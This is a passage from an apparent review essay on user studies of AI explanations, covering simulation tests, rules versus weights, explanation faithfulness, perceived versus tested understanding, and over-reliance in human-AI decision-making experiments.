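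Half of these were in what Hase and Bansal called a counterfactual simulation test. The researchers altered a case themselves and asked participants what the model would output for the new version, because this was easier to do on a large scale than having people edit the inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* and other studies of language models' explanations use the same method. It is useful for testing whether people can apply an explanation to a similar case, but it doesn't show whether they could find a change that works.

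Two results were clearly positive. LIME improved predictions about income by 11 percentage points, and similar cases improved predictions about altered inputs by 10, each with a margin of error of 9 points. But Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons, and at their threshold for significance, one would be expected to reach it by chance. The composite improved predictions about income by only 0.3 points, so having all the information at once did not obviously help. The margins of error are wide enough that any of the methods might still have had a moderate effect, and Hase and Bansal do not conclude that explanations don't work.

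The explanations lacked necessary conditions for the model's output. For example, the model had classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive. The output switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary" and other words changed too, but only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after seeing an explanation. The Anchor rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" is positive. This is only a sufficient condition, so it does not imply anything about a review without that word.

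### Rules against weights

Some of the researchers who studied how people read attribution charts in CoAX also ran a larger comparison, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which included true counterfactual simulation. They trained neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and good wines from poor ones, using six attributes for each task. They then approximated each network with two simpler models, a decision tree and a logistic regression. Participants saw the tree ("rules"), the regression's weights, or a random mixture of the two.

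Each of the 340 participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases and received feedback. For another 40 cases, they tried to reverse the output by changing one attribute. The explanation was visible in some of these trials and hidden in others.

| Correct predictions | Explanation visible | Explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, rules | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine, rules | 74.8% | 63.9% |

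Hiding the rules clearly lowered people's accuracy, while hiding the weights made no significant difference on either dataset. Neither format was better in general. For wine with the explanation hidden, people who had learned the weights were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.9% for rules. For mushrooms with the explanation visible, people using rules were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules did better there because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller and the relationships in the data were less linear.

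Interviews with 24 students in a preliminary study help explain why rules are harder to remember. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall the first attribute, its threshold, the correct branch, the next attribute and so on, and an error at any step can lead to the wrong answer. One student used a threshold of 0.56 when the correct one was 0.72. With weights, a person can remember something much simpler, such as that alcohol counts for one type of wine and vinegar taint for the other. Students who did this forgot the numbers but could still make a reasonable guess.

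These percentages don't show how much either explanation helped, because every group saw explanations in some trials. When explanations were hidden, people could draw on what they had seen in other trials. The results also cover only people who passed a comprehension test at the start, which excluded another 300 people, almost half of those who took it. Excluding them makes sense for studying how people reason with a format they can read, but a bank or hospital also has to serve users who can't read it.

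Reversing the output was harder. For wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. One might have expected rules to do better for wine, since a tree, unlike a list of weights, displays the thresholds at which its output changes.

The low score for rules may have been due less to participants' understanding than to the tree, which only approximated the network. Suppose the tree's threshold for alcohol is 11, but the network's output for a particular wine switches at 12. A participant who raises the alcohol to 11.1 has read the tree correctly but still fails. People who had seen rules made smaller changes, and the preliminary study had told participants to change the attribute as little as possible. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had chosen cases on which the simple models agreed with the network 90% of the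 time, but that figure doesn't cover cases that participants had edited. In their computer simulation of participants' reasoning, called CoXAM, larger changes succeeded more often, which fits this account.

CoXAM also suggests that many people didn't use the explanation at all in this task. By its estimate, people in the rules condition repeated a change they had made in an earlier trial about 43% of the time. This took little effort and was the least successful strategy.

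### Global weights and local attributions

Lim and colleagues claimed in 2019 that they knew of no attribution-based explanation that supported prediction and control. The wine result seems to contradict them, since weights supported both better than rules did. But these weights were global, meaning they applied to every wine, so a participant could work out how far to change an attribute. One student calculated that a mushroom's total had to fall by 290. Height had a weight of 90, so he divided 290 by 90, got a little over 3, and considered reducing the height by 4. A local attribution would have shown how much this mushroom's height contributed to the output, but not the weight he needed for this calculation.

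*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared the two more directly. A representative sample of 400 French adults imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter of them got no explanation. Each of the others saw a points system with global weights for six features, Shapley values for their own application, or the changes to the loan's amount and length that would have reversed the decision. They rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions on each topic.

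| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to change the application and get the loan (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Right answers about which change would help (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt able to predict the result of another application (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Right answers about other applications (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

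People who saw Shapley values felt better able to get the loan, but they were no better at choosing a change than people without an explanation. The points system helped with both topics. The 2019 claim therefore holds up reasonably well for controlling an output with local attributions, but poorly for global weights. It is also too strong for prediction, since visible local attributions clearly helped people in the CoAX study.

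The counterfactual group did surprisingly badly, getting only about half of the answers right on questions about the loan's amount and length, the features in their explanation. This may have been partly because the right answer was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500, and few people would expect asking for more money to help. They also did worse than the group without an explanation on questions about other features. John-Mathews suspects that counterfactuals drew their attention away from everything else, and warns that a company could exploit this. The results are preliminary, and the points system explained a different model from the other two explanations, though the two models performed about equally well.

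### When the explanation is partly wrong

Faithfulness is a popular functional measure, and researchers usually assume that people learn more from more faithful explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 people and an artificial task. Participants saw a jagged line with one stretch highlighted as important to an AI's decision. The supposed AI assigned the line to class A if that stretch contained a peak and to class B if it contained a valley. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted the class for 20 more.

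Because the researchers made up the rule, they knew which stretch mattered and could shift the highlight away from it by a set amount. They also asked people to describe the pattern the AI used.

| Overlap between the highlight and the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
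| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People who saw explanations with a 70% overlap did barely better than chance, and reducing the overlap further made little difference. It is unclear whether raising the overlap from 85% to 100% helps, since the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a benefit of 15 percentage points. A developer who raises a faithfulness score from 55% to 70% may therefore not help users at all. The exact figures apply only to this task, in which the error was always a highlight shifted to one side.

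The averages also hide large differences between people. With perfect explanations, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. Fewer people predicted well when the explanations were less faithful, and at an overlap of 70% or less, nobody got more than 75% right. Baer and colleagues don't know why so many failed even with perfect explanations. One plausible reason is that the highlight showed people where to look but not what to look for. The German doctor who asked what consequences to draw from importance scores had much the same complaint.

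Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern, such as the line's overall trend. They may have picked up the right pattern without being able to name it, or used a different one that often gave the same answer. Forward simulation can't distinguish these possibilities, and the second would be worrying in practice because the other pattern would eventually give wrong predictions. When the highlight was shifted, a participant could also describe exactly what she had seen and still be wrong about the AI.

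### Feeling that one understands

Ratings are much easier to collect than test results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 when people received explanations written by a language model, but a rating can't establish that they understood more. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations but predicted its answers hardly any better.

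Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether empty explanations could satisfy people. Their 189 participants, all in the United States, learned to choose the age at which someone should start claiming a state pension. After each practice case, they saw the best age according to a calculator. One group got no explanation. Another got useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. A third got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run.

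In the test that followed, participants who had received useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had received empty ones and 2.87 years for those who had received none. People given useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than people given none, but the difference in average error was not quite significant. The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them, to within half a point on a scale from 1 to 7, so a developer relying on that rating would have had no reason to prefer the useful explanations. The test measured whether people had learned to make good pension decisions, which is not quite the same as understanding a model, although here the calculator defined the right answers.

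Other ratings in the same experiment did follow performance. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice session (a correlation of about 0.4) and to how much the explanations had helped them (about 0.3). They may not have been sensing their own understanding, though, because the program had shown them their error after each test case, before they filled in the questionnaire.

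Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) studied what people are rating when they say an explanation satisfies them, in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. They analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations, such as one telling a woman that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. Participants rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and the seven together accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction.

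Of these qualities, feasibility and trust mattered most. Feasibility meant whether somebody could realistically make the change, and trust here meant believing that the change would bring about the desired result. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale. The effect of completeness was about half as large. Ratings of understandability had a slightly negative effect, but that question only asked whether people had understood the phrasing.

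The importance of trust is a little uncomfortable, because people were most satisfied with explanations when they believed that the change would work, and a counterfactual can't guarantee that. Domnich and colleagues did not test comprehension, so we can't tell from their data whether the most satisfying explanations were also the best understood. The same people also gave all the ratings, so someone who liked an explanation may have scored it highly on everything.

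People can feel they understand a model better or worse than tests show. Domnich and colleagues cite two experiments on counterfactuals. In the one by Van der Waa and colleagues, counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust without significantly improving predictions. In the one by Wang and Yin, they improved comprehension but did not reliably increase confidence or trust. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, explanations that reveal a model's inner workings have raised tested understanding without significantly affecting how well people felt they understood. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with task accuracy.

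Hase and Bansal tested, case by case, whether higher ratings of explanations went with more accurate predictions. Participants rated whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did", and then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range includes zero, and even its upper end would make ratings a weak guide to accuracy. Participants gave the composite explanations some of the highest ratings, although these explanations did not clearly help them predict the output.

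*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), by contrast, found that people did understand the explanations they considered easy, as measured by questions about the information each explanation contained. They considered a picture of the model's decision boundary easy and did well on it, but thought a description of the model's architecture was hard and did badly. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings correlated with correct predictions when the highlight was in exactly the right place, but not when it was shifted.

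These findings are compatible if people can judge how well they have followed an explanation but not how accurately it describes the model or how far it applies to new cases. Someone who reads that the exercise device counts a pace above 3 as exercise would understand the sentence and rate her understanding highly, but she would have no way of knowing that the rule fails during a fever. On this view, ratings help find confusing charts but would rarely reveal that a clear explanation is misleading.

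Psychologists call overconfidence about complex systems the illusion of explanatory depth. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes an experiment in which people consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to apply it, so the order of the questions matters. John-Mathews collected ratings before the test so that the test would not influence them, which may partly explain why people who saw Shapley values were so optimistic about getting the loan.

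## Testing whether people benefit

A person can understand a model well and still make bad decisions with it. Simulation tests measure whether people can predict the model's output, but a doctor has to decide whether a patient needs intensive care, and the right answer depends on the patient. Knowing how the model works helps her only if it lets her tell its good answers from its bad ones. Understanding a model's predictions is plausibly a prerequisite for working well with it, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues believe, but it may not help a user much by itself. The woman on the exercise bike could learn the device's rules by heart and still trust it at the gym if she didn't realize that pedalling barely registers as pace.

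Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Both are defined by whether the output turned out to be right, so a sensible decision can still count as a failure. If a model is right in 95 cases out of 100 and nobody can tell which five are wrong, accepting every output is sensible, but five of those decisions count as over-reliance.

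Suppose a doctor uses a model to make yes-or-no decisions about 100 patients, and the model is right for 70 of them. An equally skilled colleague decides about the same patients with the same model, but also sees explanations of its predictions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right output | 54 | 62 |
| Rejects a right output (under-reliance) | 16 | 8 |
| Accepts a wrong output (over-reliance) | 12 | 20 |
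| Rejects a wrong output | 18 | 10 |
| Total agreements with the model | 66 | 82 |
| Total right decisions | 72 | 72 |

The colleague agrees with the model 16 more times. Eight of those agreements prevent a mistake and eight cause one, so her accuracy is the same, but the explanations have replaced one kind of error with another. A researcher would miss this by measuring only agreement, which would suggest that explanations build trust, or only accuracy, which would suggest that they do nothing.

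For yes-or-no decisions, the relationship is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

where *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *a* is how often the person accepts right outputs and *b* is how often she accepts wrong ones. With *p* at 0.7, an explanation that raised both *a* and *b* by 10 percentage points would add seven right decisions per hundred and remove three. Accuracy would rise by four points although she had become no better at spotting errors. A gain in accuracy can therefore come from a good model and a more obedient user.

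### A transparent model whose errors people missed

One hope for transparent models is that people who can see how a model works will catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, but the researchers built both versions to give the same rounded price for almost every apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from the presentation.

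In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow their model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model alone.

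The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights, including the one that caused the error, still stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't. Because the apartment was invented, the researchers couldn't measure exactly how wrong people were. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also gave less accurate prices than those who didn't, and people with no model gave the most accurate prices. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, had similar results.

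Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. When there was no message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but there was no significant difference between the groups when the message appeared. This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the message could also help people who had missed the problem for some other reason.

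Understanding the model may also have done some harm. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-feature model's weights gave prices close to the model's even before they saw its prediction for the apartment, apparently because they had begun to value apartments as it did. A person who has absorbed a model's rule no longer has an independent opinion to check the model against.

### Explanations against a confidence score

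Many early experiments found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the AI alone would have been more accurate than people with its help. Almost anything that made people defer to the AI would therefore have looked like a success. In one experiment, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

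Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. For the reviews, they also paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

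Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but no kind of explanation helped significantly more than showing just the recommendation and confidence.

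The reason is similar to what the invented table shows. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, the explanations also helped somewhat when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were so obvious that people learned to be wary of it.

People were no more accurate when they saw convincing phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand than when they saw phrases a program had chosen. On beer reviews, however, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's assistance helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

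### A hundred experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, expressing each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). For decisions between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results, this shortfall was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

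Including explanations in an experiment made no significant difference to either comparison, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might want to put less emphasis on both. I would be a little more hesitant to give up on explanations.

The analysis compared experiments that differed in tasks, models and participants as well as explanations, and their results varied greatly. It also compared people assisted by AI with whichever performed better alone, the human or the AI, but the direct way to test an explanation is to compare people who receive it with people who don't.

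In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same studies and checked whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of human or AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48.

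Feedback could plausibly help, since people can't discover that a persuasive explanation accompanies wrong answers unless somebody tells them which answers were wrong. But none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and showing explanations alongside the confidence score still worked no better than showing the score alone. Their participants did outperform the AI, so in Berger and colleagues' analysis an experiment like theirs can count in favour of explanations with feedback, even though the explanations made no difference.

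### Four kinds of explanation for a loan

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared several kinds of explanation. Their 288 participants decided whether to approve loans. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four other groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each: similar past applications, SHAP scores, a rule, or three counterfactuals. Everyone practiced on eight loans with feedback, then decided on eight more without feedback. Participants read that the AI was 83% accurate, but it was right about only five of the final eight loans, because Cau and Spano wanted to see how people handled its errors.

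Cau and Spano had expected SHAP scores to produce the most accurate decisions, which the data did not support. The abstract reports that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the result (*p* = 0.0149) did not meet their threshold of 0.01, which they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. People also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores.

In a further analysis, Cau and Spano report that when the AI was right, counterfactuals were associated with more reliance but lower accuracy. These results can't both hold in a yes-or-no task, because accepting a right prediction is the same as being right. The figures make sense together if counterfactuals mostly led people to reject wrong predictions and made little difference to right ones. Designers would want that effect, but the analysis was exploratory and only three of the predictions were wrong.

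The AI's confidence had a much clearer effect. When the AI wrongly approved a loan with high confidence, 85% of participants agreed. When it correctly rejected one with low confidence, 56% overruled it.

Cau and Spano also measured Need for Cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much somebody enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored highly were no more accurate than the others (*p* = 0.78) and did not find the task significantly easier, although one might expect them to get more out of explanations.

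### Explanations in conversation and in prose

If different users have different questions, letting them ask might work better than choosing an explanation for them. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with 306 people who were also deciding on loans. Some used an assistant that answered Why, Why Not, How To and What If questions with SHAP, counterfactuals, a decision tree and a tool for changing the inputs. Others had the same kinds of explanation on a dashboard.

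The conversation improved understanding and trust only slightly compared with the dashboard, even though it offered most of the intelligibility types on request and in plain language. People over-relied on the AI with both, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth and led people to overestimate what the AI could do.

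In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether somebody had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Some saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, and exploratory analyses suggest that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

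The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people each answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers had picked questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right about six of the ten.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
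| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance, and the people who saw them were the only group to beat its 60% accuracy. The difference in accuracy was statistically clear, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. Even this group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

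Cohen and colleagues found nothing similar for visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 people were 37.0% accurate alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. In another study, with 100 people, showing written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities was not significantly better than showing the prediction alone.

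### Why the benefits are so small

Perhaps people don't engage with explanations. Reading one takes effort, and it is easier to treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Research by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice, supports this view. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, according to He and colleagues.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Marusich and colleagues revealed their explanations word by word and withheld the response buttons until the text was complete, but people still became no more accurate, though they could have waited without reading. Cau and Spano's participants ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. People who enjoy thinking also did no better in that study, although a personality questionnaire is only a rough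 guide to how hard someone thinks about a particular loan. In the apartment experiments, the problem may even have been that people focused too much on the weights.

Another possibility is that explanations don't help people check the answer. A SHAP chart can show that a short credit history counted against an applicant, but a reader can't use it to verify whether the applicant would repay. The same is true of a paragraph about why a student will probably fail. A reader can, however, check an argument about an LSAT question by comparing each step with the passage. This would explain why Cohen and colleagues found a benefit for the LSAT but not for the puzzles, where a description of a visual pattern may be about as hard to check as the pattern itself.

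That account must also explain why the experts' explanations helped less with the same kind of question. Cohen and colleagues took them from Bansal and colleagues, who had written a supporting argument for every answer in the same tone and at the same length, so the argument for a wrong answer was written to sound as good as the argument for the right one. ChatGPT-5's arguments may have been longer, or visibly weaker when its answer was wrong. This is a guess, but if it is right, a checkable task is not enough, and people must also be able to see the mistakes in the explanation.

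A third view is that the experiments left no room for improvement. An explanation can raise people's accuracy above the AI's only if people can correct some of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. People classified birds more accurately than the AI (81% against 73%), and the two together reached 90%. But people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (55% against 73%), and the combination reached only 69%, less than the AI alone.

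Lack of room to improve on the AI is a good reason why people with AI so often do worse than AI alone, but a much less convincing reason why explanations add so little. Bansal and colleagues deliberately gave people room to improve on the AI, and people did, but they did so just as well with a confidence score as with explanations. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong about four puzzles in ten, and explanations didn't help people correct it either. The difficulty of checking the AI's answers fits more of these results than the other two accounts do, though the evidence for it rests heavily on one small LSAT study.

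### Remedies for over-reliance

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's should protect their independent judgement, and the clinicians who tried the intensive care tool asked for something like it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, all 1,000 participants priced every apartment before they heard about the model. Those who then saw its weights were no worse at correcting its errors than those who didn't. But because everyone committed first, the experiment can't show that committing was the reason.

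In a study by He and colleagues, everyone also decided alone first, and people still over-relied on the AI. Committing to an answer first can also make people rely on the AI too little, because they hold on to their bad judgements as well as their good ones. In Cohen and colleagues' three-stage study, participants knew that the AI was about 76% accurate, yet their own accuracy stayed below 50% after they saw its answers. The more confident they had been at the start, the less likely they were to switch.

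Cognitive forcing has a different drawback. Cau and Spano report that in Buçinca and colleagues' study, people who enjoy thinking performed better in general, yet they trusted and liked the forcing designs less than simple explanations. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably drop the forcing design, even though it worked.

Wang and colleagues proposed reducing anchoring by showing people evidence for more than one answer. Bansal and colleagues tested this by highlighting the words that supported each of the two most likely answers. In their pilot study, this reduced the harm when the AI was wrong but also the benefit when it was right. They then tried an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People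 who doubted the AI's answer may not have been able to work out the right one themselves.

Warnings about unusual cases did better in the apartment experiments. They may have worked because they drew attention to the apartment instead of the model. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments would mislead the model. In practice, a program would have to detect such cases, and people might start to ignore its warnings if too many were false alarms.

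Researchers can also train a model to write explanations that improve decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, had people judge whether a person or an AI had written a short post. The explanations only suggested what to look for, such as neatly balanced phrases, and gave no verdict. The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from volunteers and trained a program to predict how people would respond to a given explanation. They then trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer.

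In an experiment with 1,277 new participants, people were right 50.2% of the time with the post alone and 63.8% with these explanations. The best of the other methods reached 55.2%. Training on which explanations people preferred, a common way to improve chatbots, did no better than 55.2%. The method also raised accuracy in guessing whether a speech in Congress came from a Democrat or a Republican, from 50.7% to 61.7%.

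This is a large improvement, but it may not come from better reasoning. When an AI had written the post, 81% of the new explanations pointed to signs of AI authorship, compared with less than 40% for every other method. Readers could have simply taken those signs as a verdict. If so, a plain verdict might have helped them more, since a language model that did the volunteers' original task was right 76.4% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw only the model's verdict, so it can't show whether people learned to judge the posts from the explanations or just followed the answer they implied.
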